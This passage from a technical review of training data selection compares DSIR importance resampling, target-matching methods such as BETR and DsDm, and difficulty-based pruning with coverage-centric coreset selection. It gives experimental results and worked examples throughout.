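The final step is a Gumbel top-k draw with these weights. Xie's team selected 100 million documents from all of The Pile in 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores, and computing the weights took nearly all of that time.

The formula is Moore and Lewis's score with a simpler language model, the opposite sign and no division by length. DSIR differs from their method mainly in adding random noise before taking the top k. Xie and colleagues prove that if the weights are correct up to a constant, the distribution of the selected texts' features converges to the target distribution as the pool grows. They illustrate this with a pool of coin flips that is 90% heads and a target of fair flips. Selecting the ten flips with the highest weights always gives ten tails. Resampling gave an average split of 44 to 56 from a pool of 100 flips, 47 to 53 from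 200, and an even split from 500.

The weights on real text are much more extreme than in the coin example. A chunk of 128 words has 255 words and pairs. If two chunks differ by only 0.05 per item in their average log ratio, their log weights differ by about 12.8, and one is roughly 340,000 times as likely as the other to be picked in a single draw. Gumbel noise with a standard deviation of 1.3 will almost never reverse that order. The noise mostly affects candidates near the cutoff, so DSIR on long texts probably behaves more like a ranking than the topic example suggests. The independence assumption adds to the problem by counting a phrase and the words in it as separate evidence.

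A small target sample makes the estimates worse. When Xia and colleagues used DSIR as a baseline for LESS, they had too little target text to fit a reliable word-count model, because most buckets had few or no occurrences in the target. Using fewer buckets would have put more occurrences in each one, but it would also have caused more accidental collisions.

### Comparing sampling with ranking

Xie's team tested DSIR on general text and on single domains. For general text, they cut The Pile into about 1.7 billion chunks of 128 words and used Wikipedia and books as the target. They trained a new BERT-style model, which learns by filling in masked words, on each selected set. Each model processed about 26 billion tokens in four passes over its data. They then fine-tuned each model on the eight language-understanding tasks of the GLUE benchmark, five times per task.

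The single-domain experiments used eight classification datasets from computer science, biomedicine, news and reviews, with each dataset's unlabelled training text as the target for one selection. For each dataset, RoBERTa, an existing language model, was trained further on 25 million selected examples and then fine-tuned on the dataset. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was averaged over five seeds.

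| Selection method | General text (GLUE) | Single domains (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 80.25 | 82.58 |
| Classifier with noisy threshold | 79.85 | 82.88 |
| Classifier with top-k selection | 81.47 | 83.65 |
| Classifier with importance resampling | not tested | 83.15 |
| DSIR scores with top-k selection | 81.38 | not tested |
| DSIR | **82.30** | **83.76** |
| Hand-picked domain data | not tested | 83.46 |

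On general text, sampling beat ranking by 0.9 points when both used DSIR's scores. Randomness alone did not help, since the noisy threshold OpenAI used for GPT-3 did slightly worse than random selection. Xie and colleagues suggest that the classifier had little left to filter out, because The Pile's developers had already filtered its web text in this way. They also suspect the threshold's noise was too strong.

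DSIR's 0.9-point lead over top-k DSIR came almost entirely from two of the eight tasks. DSIR scored 54.0 to top-k DSIR's 49.9 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and 75.1 to 72.5 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Top-k DSIR was ahead on four of the other six tasks, though never by much more than half a point. The standard deviation between runs was 1.1 to 1.3 on the grammar task and 1.3 to 2.8 on the inference task, so the grammar gap is larger than the noise in fine-tuning, but the inference gap is about the same size as the noise.

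The five runs per task repeated only the fine-tuning, so their spread does not measure how much the results would change with a new pretraining run or a new random draw. Xie's team also had to train the DSIR model with a lower learning rate, because training diverged at the rate they used for the others. DSIR's lead over random selection may also come partly from filtering. The random sample came from the unfiltered Pile, while the other methods first discarded very short, repetitive or otherwise unusual chunks, which made up 48% of the total. That filter cannot explain the whole lead, since the noisy classifier also used it and did no better than random selection.

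In single domains, DSIR beat the top-k classifier by an average of 0.11 points, and each method did better on four of the eight datasets. On one small news dataset, the standard deviation across seeds was 8.3 points for the top-k classifier and 4.5 for DSIR, so a 0.11-point difference is not evidence that either method is better. Xie and colleagues suggest that diversity may matter less in a narrow domain than in general text.

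The explanation is plausible. If 95% of a target belongs to one group, a set drawn entirely from that group has a KL(selected || target) of ln(1/0.95), or 0.05, compared with 0.69 for the all-encyclopaedia set, so there is little variety for ranking to lose. The comparison of DSIR with the top-k classifier is weak support for the explanation, because the two differ in both scores and selection rule. The row for the classifier with importance resampling is more useful. When both selection rules used the classifier's scores, ranking beat resampling by 0.5 points in single domains. When both used DSIR's scores, resampling beat ranking by 0.9 points on general text. The explanation predicts this pattern, but both differences are small, and the two tests used different scores as well as different targets.

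### KL reduction

Training a model to judge each selected set is expensive, so Xie's team proposed a measure that needs only word counts:

KL reduction = KL(target || pool) − KL(target || selected).

Xie and colleagues computed KL reduction on the hashed buckets, using 100,000 examples from each set, and averaged it over the eight domain targets. For the draw of 100 documents from the three-topic pool, KL reduction would be 0.585 − 0.007, or 0.578. Across eight selection methods, the correlation between KL reduction and average F1 was 0.82, and DSIR scored highest on both. Xie and colleagues suggest using KL reduction as a check on new methods because it takes little compute.

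A correlation of 0.82 from only eight independent points has a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.97. Four of the eight methods were versions of DSIR, which selects data to match the target's word statistics, and all eight F1 averages lay within 1.2 points of one another. A high KL reduction probably goes with better performance on the target, but these data don't show how closely the two are related.

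Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, give stronger evidence with a similar measure, the cross-entropy of benchmark text under the training data's word frequencies, which equals KL(target || selected) plus a constant. They ranked the documents in DCLM, a filtered web collection, by their effect on this measure and trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on the top 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, using 70 billion tokens for each. Accuracy on the seven target benchmarks rose as the cross-entropy fell, with a correlation of −0.997. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend, so the measure did not predict more general ability.

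Neither measure captures redundancy, because a set with many copies of the same text can still have the target's word frequencies.

### Later tests

Word counts ignore meaning, so researchers have tried richer features. In a preliminary test, Xie's team estimated the weights from neural embeddings and scored 81.40 on GLUE, above random selection but below ordinary DSIR. Gu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Selection Strategies on Language Model Performance*, proposed a hybrid that combines the two kinds of estimate:

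p_hybrid = p_words^α × p_neural^(1−α).

They tested only α = 0, which leaves out the word counts. Because of limited computing power, they could select only 47,000 documents with neural features. These replaced part of a DSIR selection of 1.7 million, so about 97% of the "hybrid" set was ordinary DSIR data.

With three seeds per task, DSIR scored highest on five of six GLUE tasks and the hybrid set on the sixth. The two training sets differed by less than 3%, so their 2.9-point gap on paraphrase detection (82.8 for DSIR, 79.9 for the hybrid) is probably noise between runs. The experiment therefore shows little about neural features or about mixing them with word counts. It gives some further support to DSIR over random selection, mainly on sentence inference (61.3 against 56.9) and sentiment (87.4 against 85.0).

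Gains were smaller on pools that developers had already cleaned. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) applied DSIR to curated web text, again with Wikipedia and books as the target, and accuracy rose from 54.30 to 54.48. Running it separately on each data source gave 54.71. Keeping 95% of the documents worked best, while keeping 87.5% scored 54.25 and keeping 80% scored 54.55. The scores had no clear trend across these fractions, and removing only one document in 20 can't change the distribution very much.

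Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning the Query Space*, compared selection methods on DCLM, using a model of 411 million parameters and Wikipedia text as the target. After 0.8 billion tokens, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 34.5% for random selection, 35.1% for DSIR and 36.1% for their own method, which favours candidates that add something the selected set lacks. After 1.6 billion tokens, the averages were 37.6%, 38.8% and 39.0%. In a larger test with 4.1 billion tokens, their method led DSIR by 0.2 points. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) also reports a method that beat both DSIR and random selection, in models of 160 million parameters.

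Kim and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, training models of 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters on data from two filtered web collections, with three seeds per setting. The target was the text of the seven benchmarks. DSIR beat random selection on those benchmarks by about one point for the smaller model, but for the larger model the differences were +0.06 and −0.03. DSIR did worse than random selection on the benchmarks outside the target.

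They attribute much of DSIR's poor performance to its not dividing by document length. Most words in the pool are slightly less common in the target, so each additional word tends to lower a document's weight. DSIR therefore favoured short documents and needed about 300 million of them, averaging about 230 tokens each, to fill a budget of 70 billion tokens. Xie's team had largely avoided this problem by cutting texts into chunks of similar length and discarding very short ones.

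Kim's team then divided each log weight by the number of items in the document and took the top k without random noise. For the smaller model on DCLM, with the same seed, accuracy on the target benchmarks rose from 59.4 to 62.9, compared with 58.3 for random selection. Because they made both changes at once, the result does not separate the effect of the length correction from that of ranking. It still shows that a better estimate of the weights can matter more than sampling from them.

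### What sampling preserves and what it cannot add

Sampling preserves the target's variety as long as the features capture it. In the topic example, one-fifth of the target is forum posts, and sampling selects some of them even for a small set, unlike ranking. But DSIR can match the frequency of words and word pairs in encyclopaedia articles without matching the articles' subjects or the quality of their arguments.

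Sampling can't introduce a kind of text that the target lacks. If the pool also held 200 recipes and the target sample contained none, each recipe would have a weight of zero and could never be selected. To include some, the developer has to change the target. For example, a mixture of 90% of the original target and 10% of the pool gives every document in the pool a weight of at least 0.1. This keeps some coverage of the pool, but the selected set no longer matches the original target.

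Sampling doesn't remove redundancy either, because it gives two copies of a document the same weight and can draw both. Suppose 50 of the 100 encyclopaedia articles are copies of one article. A draw of 100 documents would then contain about 22 of those copies on average, and its divergence over topics would still be 0.007. If the developer removes the duplicates first, the pool has only 51 different articles, and the largest set that matches the target exactly falls from 200 documents to 102.

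## Targets that misrepresent what the model will be used for

Importance resampling can closely match a training set to a target distribution, but the target is only a guess about how people will use the model. Suppose the developer in the three-topic example matches the target perfectly, with 50% encyclopaedia articles, 30% news stories and 20% forum posts. After release, people mostly type informal questions, so the text the model has to handle is 20% encyclopaedia, 30% news and 50% forum.

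| Training set | Encyclopaedia | News | Forum | KL(real use \|\| set) | KL(original target \|\| set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the target | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.275 | 0 |
| Random selection | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.047 | 0.585 |
| Even blend of the two | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.030 | 0.117 |

The matched set exactly reproduces the wrong distribution, and its divergence from real use is nearly six times that of a random sample. The blend, which takes half its documents from the matched set and half from a random sample, is closer to real use than either because real use happens to lie between them. When the target is right, the blend does worse than the matched set, with a divergence of 0.117 instead of zero. If the developer expected real use to be either the original target or this alternative, the blend would have a lower expected divergence than the matched set once the chance of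 the alternative exceeded about one in three.

Whether matching beats random selection depends on a single average:

KL(real use || pool) − KL(real use || target) = average of ln( T(x) / P(x) ) over real use.

The right-hand side is the average log importance weight of the documents in real use. The log weights are 1.61 for encyclopaedia articles, 0 for news and −1.10 for forum posts, so the average here is 0.2 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 1.10, or −0.23. A negative average means the pool is closer to real use than the target is. If news stays at 30%, matching the target is better only when encyclopaedia articles make up more than about 28% of real use. A developer can estimate this average from a fairly small sample of real queries without knowing the exact mix.

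A larger target sample would not have helped, because the error came from the sample's source. A fair sample of 100 real documents would estimate the three shares with an expected divergence of about 0.01. A small sample can still miss rare material, since a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use has a 37% chance of not appearing in a fair sample of 100. The matched set would then leave out that kind of text, as it did the recipes in the earlier example. Blending prevents this as long as the pool contains such text. The blend's share of every group is at least half the group's share in either mix, so its divergence from any real use is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than that of the better mix.

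### Selecting for the wrong dataset

Xie and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch with DSIR. They took eight models, each trained on data selected for a different dataset (two datasets from each of four domains), and fine-tuned each one separately on all eight datasets. On average, F1 was 6% lower with the worst of the eight training sets than with the one selected for the dataset being tested. On HyperPartisan, a small collection of news articles, it was 30% lower.

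The 6% figure overstates the typical loss, because the lowest of several noisy scores is low partly by chance. HyperPartisan is also the noisiest of the eight, although a 30% drop is much larger than the noise. The averages over many pairs are more informative.

| Data for further training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Selected for the dataset itself | 83.8 |
| Selected for the other dataset in the same domain | 82.9 |
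| Random selection from The Pile | 82.6 |
| No further training | 82.2 |
| Selected for a dataset in another domain | 81.2 |

Selecting for a neighbouring dataset kept a lead of only about 0.3 points over random selection. Selecting for another domain did worse than both random selection and no extra training. The selection method was the same in every case, so the worse results come from the target.

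### Aiming at one benchmark, ten or 39

Pretraining has the same problem on a larger scale, since a general model has no single task to match. BETR ranks documents by their closeness to questions from any chosen set of benchmarks. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues first targeted one benchmark at a time. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter specialist models on 140 billion tokens each and tested every specialist on all ten benchmarks.

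Each specialist came first, or tied for first, on its own benchmark. The TriviaQA specialist scored 48.8 on those trivia questions, against 33.7 for a model trained on unfiltered data. The HellaSwag specialist scored 61.5 on choosing the most plausible continuation of a short scene, against the unfiltered model's 56.1, but its TriviaQA score fell to 15.6, less than half the unfiltered model's. Five of the ten specialists averaged below the unfiltered model's 56.0 across the ten benchmarks.

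Specialising did help with related tasks. Selecting data for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised the score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 27.4 to 48.1. Selecting data for all ten benchmarks together produced a model that averaged 62.3, higher than any specialised model, and ranked between second and fourth on each benchmark.

All ten benchmarks were in the joint target, which seems to work well for them, but the result is little evidence about tasks outside it. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore collected 39 other benchmarks and trained further 7-billion-parameter models, this time on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used two pools, a lightly filtered web crawl and Nemotron-CC, which also contains web pages that a language model has rephrased.

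| Training data | Web crawl: ten common benchmarks | Web crawl: 39 others | Nemotron-CC: ten common benchmarks | Nemotron-CC: 39 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | **66.5** | 44.2 | **67.5** | 48.5 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | **46.4** | 66.6 | **50.6** |

On the web crawl, targeting the ten common benchmarks added 3.2 points on those benchmarks but left the average on the other 39 unchanged at 44.2. The average stayed the same even though accuracy on language understanding rose from 44.2 to 47.7, because accuracy on symbolic problems such as arithmetic and algorithms fell from 22.5 to 20.8. The ten benchmarks look varied because they cover world knowledge, common sense and language understanding, but they contain little symbolic reasoning. On Nemotron-CC, the same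 target improved results on the other 39 benchmarks by 3.5 points over unfiltered data, but it still trailed the DCLM-Baseline classifier by about two points.

The model aimed at the 39 benchmarks had an advantage on them, because its target included their test questions, while the ten-benchmark target used only training questions. The advantage is probably small, since using test questions instead of training questions changed the ten-benchmark average by only 0.1 points in a separate check. The model's score on the ten benchmarks it wasn't aimed at is more useful evidence. On those, it beat training on unfiltered data by 1.7 points on both pools.

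DCLM-Baseline did about as well as BETR aimed at the 39, and its selection also had a target. Its developers trained a classifier to recognise simple explanations from a Reddit forum and a set of chatbot instructions, and they chose those examples by testing candidates against benchmarks. The two methods shared only 32% of their top-ranked documents, even though they performed similarly. The two BETR selections shared 47% but produced models with different strengths, so overlap between selected sets is a poor guide to what the models will be good at.

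Mizrahi's team added the 39 benchmarks to the target in two random orders and measured accuracy on the ten common ones. In both orders and on both pools, accuracy was flat from one benchmark to five and then rose as they added more. This suggests that a handful of tasks is too few to represent general use.

But adding sources did not always help. Aiming BETR at text collections instead of benchmarks, again with 140 billion tokens of training, produced scores that varied widely on the ten common benchmarks.

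| Target for BETR | Average on ten common benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GitHub | 52.3 |
| arXiv papers | 52.6 |
| Wikipedia | 55.9 |
| No selection | 56.0 |
| StackExchange | 56.3 |
| Explanations and chatbot instructions | 60.2 |
| Mathematics questions | 60.4 |
| All six collections together | 59.6 |
| The 39 other benchmarks | 60.9 |

Wikipedia, a common target for general models, gave no improvement over unfiltered data. The mathematics questions did nearly as well as 39 benchmarks, even though few of the ten test benchmarks are about mathematics. Combining all six collections gave a lower score than either of the best two alone. A broad target can therefore do worse than a narrow one that happens to select useful text, and it is hard to predict which narrow target that will be.

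### A poor target or a poor measure of closeness

A selection method can fail because its target is wrong, or because its measure of closeness to the target has little to do with what the model learns. The experiments above mostly change the target and keep the measure fixed. *DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) changed the measure as well.

Their method, DsDm, estimates how much each candidate would change a model's loss on the target tasks if it were included in the training set. It approximates the loss after training on a set S as a sum of separate effects,

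predicted loss(S) = Σᵢ θᵢ, summed over the examples i in S,

and selects the k examples with the lowest θ, which are those expected to reduce the loss most. To estimate the effects, Engstrom's team computed gradients on four small models of 125 million parameters. Like LESS, DsDm therefore ignores redundancy among the examples it selects.

In the first test, each method selected training data for four tasks, one at a time, from about 217 million chunks of web text. DsDm improved a small model on every task. DSIR and a text classifier like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 did not reliably beat random selection, and they matched DsDm only on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage.

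The selected documents suggest a reason. For SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the text-similarity methods chose formal, encyclopaedic prose. DsDm chose text containing questions and definitions, including an advertisement for sofas. This text looks less like SQuAD but may be more relevant to answering questions. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that word overlap misses how instructions define a task, and LAMBADA was the only one of the four tasks without instructions. Some of the text DsDm chose for other tasks looked like nonsense, so this explanation is probably incomplete.

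They then combined three of the tasks, LAMBADA, SQuAD and Jeopardy (a set of quiz questions), into one target to try to improve general ability, which they measured on 15 other benchmarks. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the selected data matched a larger model trained on randomly selected data with twice the compute, a compute multiplier of 2. Both models had a simple average accuracy of 38.3% across the 15 benchmarks, compared with 35.2% for DSIR, 35.6% for the classifier and 36.3% for random selection with the same compute as DsDm.

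This comparison is not quite fair, because the targets for DSIR and the classifier were Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, while DsDm's target was a set of tasks. In a more informative test, all the methods had the same three tasks as their target, and DSIR and the classifier still did no better than random selection. The variety of the target therefore can't explain DsDm's gain by itself.

The target still shaped which benchmarks improved. Accuracy rose from 7.5 to 15.6 on questions about news articles and from 40.6 to 48.1 on questions about facts in Wikidata. It fell from 44.9 to 42.3 on HellaSwag, which does not closely resemble any of the targets. The 15 benchmarks were new to the method, but several closely resembled the three target tasks, so the twofold gain is weaker evidence about unforeseen uses than it first appears. Selecting data for LAMBADA alone also led to lower accuracy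 on world knowledge than random selection, so a better measure did not prevent a narrow target from hurting performance elsewhere.

More recent experiments also separate the two problems. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) introduces a way to measure how close two texts are. Each text is run through an existing language model to find the small set of neurons that contribute most to processing it, and two texts are close if they share many of those neurons. The developers trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on the top 20% of a pool of 150 billion tokens, with six benchmarks as targets.

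| Selection method | One benchmark at a time | All six together |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| BETR | 48.8 | 44.4 |
| Shared neurons | 49.8 | 48.5 |

In the first column, each benchmark's score comes from a model trained for that benchmark, while in the second, all six scores come from one model. With one model, BETR lost its whole advantage over random selection, and the neuron method kept most of its advantage. BETR can still work with several targets, since Mizrahi's team found a gain of six points with ten benchmarks and a larger model. Their version scored each document once, by its best rank for any question. The 2026 test instead gave each benchmark a sixth of the budget and merged the six selections without removing repeats, so some of the loss may come from the merging rule. The test does show that a mixed target offers little protection when the method turns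 it into a training set badly.

The strictness of selection matters too. In *DAiSy*, Fan and Jaggi (2026) compared two ways of scoring documents during a model's training. The simpler one measured the similarity between a document's embedding and the average embedding of the target examples. The other used a small, continually updated linear model to predict how well each document's gradient matched the target's. The target was a set of questions from five benchmarks, and the models had 720 million parameters.

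| Selection | Five target benchmarks | LAMBADA (not in the target) |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 55.1 | 42.9 |
| Embedding similarity, keeping one token in 4 | 58.3 | 44.7 |
| Learned score, keeping one token in 4 | 58.8 | 46.6 |
| Embedding similarity, keeping one token in 64 | 60.7 | 32.9 |
| Learned score, keeping one token in 64 | 63.1 | 37.6 |

With mild selection, both measures improved scores on the targeted benchmarks and on LAMBADA. With strict selection, the targeted scores kept rising, but the LAMBADA score fell by ten points with embedding similarity and by five with the learned score, the better measure. Loss on ordinary web text also rose with both measures as selection became stricter.

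Not every task outside the target got worse. At the strictest setting, the learned score raised accuracy from 19.8 to 25.6 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that was also absent from the target. This makes sense because three of the five targeted benchmarks were about science. A task's similarity to the target therefore matters more than whether the target includes it.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with their word-frequency ranking. On FineWeb-Edu, a web collection filtered for educational value, the ranking raised the accuracy of a 1.34-billion-parameter model from 59.1 to 61.9 on seven targeted benchmarks and from 42.6 to 43.4 on four others. DSIR, with the same target, lowered accuracy on the four others by 1.5 points. BETR also gained on the targeted benchmarks but lost accuracy on the others. A poor measure can therefore make a narrow target harmful when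 it would otherwise have been roughly harmless.

### Whether a varied target removes the conflict

Developers might resolve the conflict between matching a target and covering varied data by choosing a varied target, since matching it would preserve variety. The 39-benchmark experiment is good evidence for part of this, because a broad target improved performance on tasks that were not in it. Benchmarks are also a reasonable place to look for a varied target, since each reflects someone's judgment that a task is worth doing.

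But if the developer keeps broadening the target by adding more kinds of text in their usual proportions, it comes to resemble the pool, the importance weights approach one, and matching becomes random selection. Fan and Jaggi tested a target close to this extreme, 976 web documents drawn evenly from 16 topics. For models of 124 million parameters, average accuracy over eight benchmarks was between 42.7 and 43.6, depending on how strict the selection was, against 43.2 for random selection. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) also reports no consistent gain from target data when the pool already resembled the target.

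A second target in the same experiment contained 721 web documents that a classifier had rated highly for educational quality. It contained no benchmark questions, yet average accuracy rose to between 45.0 and 46.5. The selection favoured science and academic text and almost eliminated spam and shop pages. Training on it gave a higher loss on ordinary web text than training on a random selection, 3.17 against 2.89 at the strictest setting. The target was useful because it left out some kinds of web text, and the higher loss matters only if the model will have to handle ordinary web text.

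A varied target also doesn't guarantee a varied training set. Fan and Jaggi tested selection from a pool in six languages, about half of it Chinese, with a benchmark target balanced across the six. When they ranked the data by a learned score and kept one token in 16, about 80% of the training data was Chinese. Loss on the benchmarks improved for the first 5 billion tokens and then worsened, ending about level with random selection, because the model got better at Chinese and worse at the other five languages. Giving each language a fixed share of the selected tokens, as CRAFT does with its clusters, would have kept the languages balanced, though it would not have balanced the topics within each one.

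The person who makes the target therefore needs to know in advance which kinds of text and task the model must handle, since leaving one out is the most harmful mistake. They also need to know roughly which of these are more common in real use than in the pool, because matching beats random selection only if the target shifts the proportions in the right direction. They don't need to know the full distribution of real use. For a model with a definite job, usage records may supply both kinds of knowledge. Even then, Xie and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to collect a representative sample for a coding model or how much weight to give each task.

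Nobody knows before release what a general model will be used for, so a varied target is a guess about which tasks will matter. A developer can allow for error by keeping part of the training set random or by changing the target sample. Everaert and Potts suggest adding evenly spread points to the sample so that the selection also covers regions where it has no examples. Either way, the developer has to decide how much of the training set to devote to uses the target leaves out, which depends on how likely the target is to be wrong.

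## Pruning by difficulty and the loss of coverage

Some selection methods use only the pool, with no target sample. They score each example by difficulty and keep the ones that are hardest for a model to learn. The idea is that after a thousand similar pictures of a ship, a model gains little from another easy one. Researchers developed most of these methods on image datasets whose training and test images come from the same source. The pool is then a fair sample of the target, so any lack of variety in the selected set comes from the selection rule.

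### Three difficulty scores

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count how often a model forgets each example. A forgetting event happens when the model classifies an example correctly and then misclassifies it the next time it comes up in training. Examples the model never learns rank as the most forgotten. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, 31.3% of the images had no forgetting events in any of five training runs. Leaving out a large share of the least forgotten images had little effect on accuracy.

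Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, use the size of the model's error instead. Let p be the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes, and let y have a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The score is

error norm = average of ‖p − y‖ over several training runs.

Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The error norm is 0.37 if the first class is correct and 1.16 if the third is. Paul's team averaged the score over ten runs and found it useful after only a few epochs, or passes over the data. A network trained on the highest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 was slightly more accurate than one trained on all of it.

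The margin is the model's output for the correct class minus its largest output for any other class. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) averages it over all training epochs, so a low average indicates a hard example. The paper introduced this score to find images with wrong labels, and such images are a weakness of all three scores. A picture of a dog labelled "truck" is very hard to learn, so a rule that keeps the hardest examples will keep it. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the mislabelled images were among the most forgotten. Paul and colleagues found that even with the original labels, the best 40% of CIFAR-10 to train on left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images.

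### Failure at high pruning rates

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, compared the three scores with random selection on CIFAR-10. They trained a new network on each selected subset and averaged its test accuracy over five runs. Training on the whole dataset gave 95.23%.

| Selection method | 30% pruned | 50% pruned | 70% pruned | 80% pruned | 90% pruned |
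|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 94.33 | 93.40 | 90.94 | 87.98 | **79.04** |
| Most forgotten | 95.36 | **95.29** | 90.56 | 62.74 | 34.03 |
| Largest error norm | **95.44** | 94.61 | 87.48 | 70.32 | 22.33 |
| Lowest margin | 95.07 | 95.26 | **91.36** | 57.84 | 28.06 |

Up to a pruning rate of 50%, all three scores beat random selection. At 90%, the forgetting score gave 34.03% accuracy, 45 points below random selection and not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Random selection also did better on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, where keeping the tenth of the examples with the lowest margins gave 9.93%, against 52.34% for a random tenth. *Data Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that random selection beat every scoring method in the most extreme cases.

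Paul and colleagues noticed a sharp drop in accuracy at extreme pruning rates and suspected that the rule was excluding whole groups of images. Zheng and colleagues later developed this explanation. Easy images tend to be typical ones, so they lie close together in the densest parts of the data. Removing the easiest 30% leaves plenty of typical images, but removing the easiest 90% can leave none.

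### Distance to the nearest kept example

To test this, Zheng's team needed a measure of coverage that does not depend on one choice of radius. For each share p of the test distribution, they found the radius r at which balls around the kept examples cover that share, and then averaged r over all values of p. The result equals the expected distance from a test point to the nearest kept example:

AUC(S) = E[ min d(x, x′) over x′ in S ].

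Averaging the covering radius over every percentage of test points gives the average distance from a test point to its nearest kept example, because the radius needed to cover, say, 30% of the test points is the distance within which 30% of them have a kept neighbour. If four test points lie 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 from their nearest kept examples, the measure is 0.5. Lower values mean better coverage. Zheng's team measured the distance between examples using their activations in a network trained on the full data.

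| Subset of CIFAR-10 | Images kept | Mean distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 90% pruned | 5,000 | 0.589 | 79.04 |
| Most forgotten, 90% pruned | 5,000 | 0.631 | 34.03 |
| Lowest margin, 90% pruned | 5,000 | 0.646 | 28.06 |
| Most forgotten, 80% pruned | 10,000 | 0.580 | 62.74 |
| Lowest margin, 80% pruned | 10,000 | 0.586 | 57.84 |

At a pruning rate of 90%, both difficulty scores had worse coverage than random selection, as the explanation predicts. But in the last two rows, the 10,000 most forgotten images lie slightly closer to the test data than the 5,000 random images do, and there are twice as many of them, yet they gave an accuracy 16 points lower. Poor coverage, at least by this measure, can't be the only cause of the failure.

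One likely reason is that the measure ignores labels. Hard images often look like members of another class, so the nearest kept neighbour of an ordinary cat may be an odd-looking dog. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, defines the impurity of a selection as the share of pool examples whose nearest selected example has a different label. A set of hard examples could have a small mean distance but a high impurity.

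### The covering-radius bound

The theoretical case for coverage comes from a bound that Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved for a related problem, choosing which unlabelled examples to have people label. The covering radius δ is the largest distance from any pool example to its nearest selected example. With probability at least 1 − γ, the average loss on the pool differs from the average loss on the selected set by at most

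δ (λ_ℓ + λ_η L C) + √( L² ln(1/γ) / (2n) ).

Here n is the size of the pool, C is the number of classes and L is the largest possible loss. The constant λ_ℓ limits how fast the loss can change with distance, and λ_η does the same for the probability of each label.

The proof compares each pool example with a selected example at most δ away and assumes that the trained model has zero loss on the selected example. For a given label, the loss on the pool example is then at most λ_ℓ δ. The pool example may also have a different label, since each class's probability can differ by up to λ_η δ between the two examples. With C classes and a loss of at most L on each, this adds at most λ_η L C δ. The square-root term accounts for randomness in the labels and shrinks as the pool grows.

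The bound assumes zero training error, which Sener and Savarese concede is not entirely realistic. Equilbey points out that it also requires a selection rule that does not use the labels of the examples it leaves out. Difficulty scores usually violate this condition because developers compute them by training on the whole labelled pool. The bound therefore does not strictly apply to difficulty pruning unless each image determines its label.

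The bound may also be too loose to be useful. Equilbey shows that, when every label is certain, it is informative only if the radius is smaller than the distance between the two closest examples of different classes, divided by the number of classes C. With ten classes and a closest pair one unit apart, the radius would have to be below 0.1. In Equilbey's experiments, selections with a smaller covering radius did not consistently have a smaller loss gap, which the radius is meant to control. On two sets of handwritten digits, selecting for a small mean distance, as facility-location methods do, gave higher accuracy than random selection. This supports Zheng's choice of the mean over the maximum, which a single outlier can determine.

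Zheng and colleagues extended the bound to sets that cover only a share p of the distribution, but their version seems to be missing a term. Their proof uses the probability that a random example is covered as the probability that the average loss obeys the bound. If a tenth of the distribution lies far from every kept example, a model could have the maximum loss L on all of it, and the average loss would stay near 0.1L however large the pool was. Adding (1 − p)L to the bound would account for this. The correction strengthens their argument because the bound then directly includes the loss from omitting a group.

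### Dropping the hardest examples and sampling in bands

The remedy that Zheng's team propose is coverage-centric coreset selection (CCS). A coreset is a small subset meant to stand in for the full data. CCS uses an existing difficulty score in a different way:

1. Remove the hardest examples, up to a chosen share β of the dataset.
2. Divide the range of the remaining scores into 50 bands of equal width.
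3. Give each band an equal share of the budget. If a band has too few examples, keep all of them and divide what is left over among the other bands.
4. Draw at random within each band.

Suppose a developer wants 100 of 1,000 images, sets β to 10% and uses three bands. CCS first removes the 100 hardest images, which leaves 600 easy, 270 medium and 30 hard images. The hard band has fewer than its equal share of 33, so CCS keeps all 30 hard images and takes 35 from each of the other bands. A random sample of 100 from the original 1,000 would contain about 60 easy and 27 medium images. Top-k selection would keep the 100 hardest images, which CCS removes.

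With 90% of CIFAR-10 pruned, CCS reached 86.08% accuracy with the margin score, 7.04 points above random selection, and 85.70% with the forgetting score. On ImageNet, where Zheng's team trained each model only once, CCS beat random selection by 5.02 points. The team also tested the two parts of CCS separately, using the forgetting score.

| Selection method | 50% pruned | 80% pruned | 90% pruned |
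|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 93.40 | 87.98 | 79.04 |
| Most forgotten | **95.29** | 62.74 | 34.03 |
| Sampling in bands only | 95.13 | 81.82 | 59.35 |
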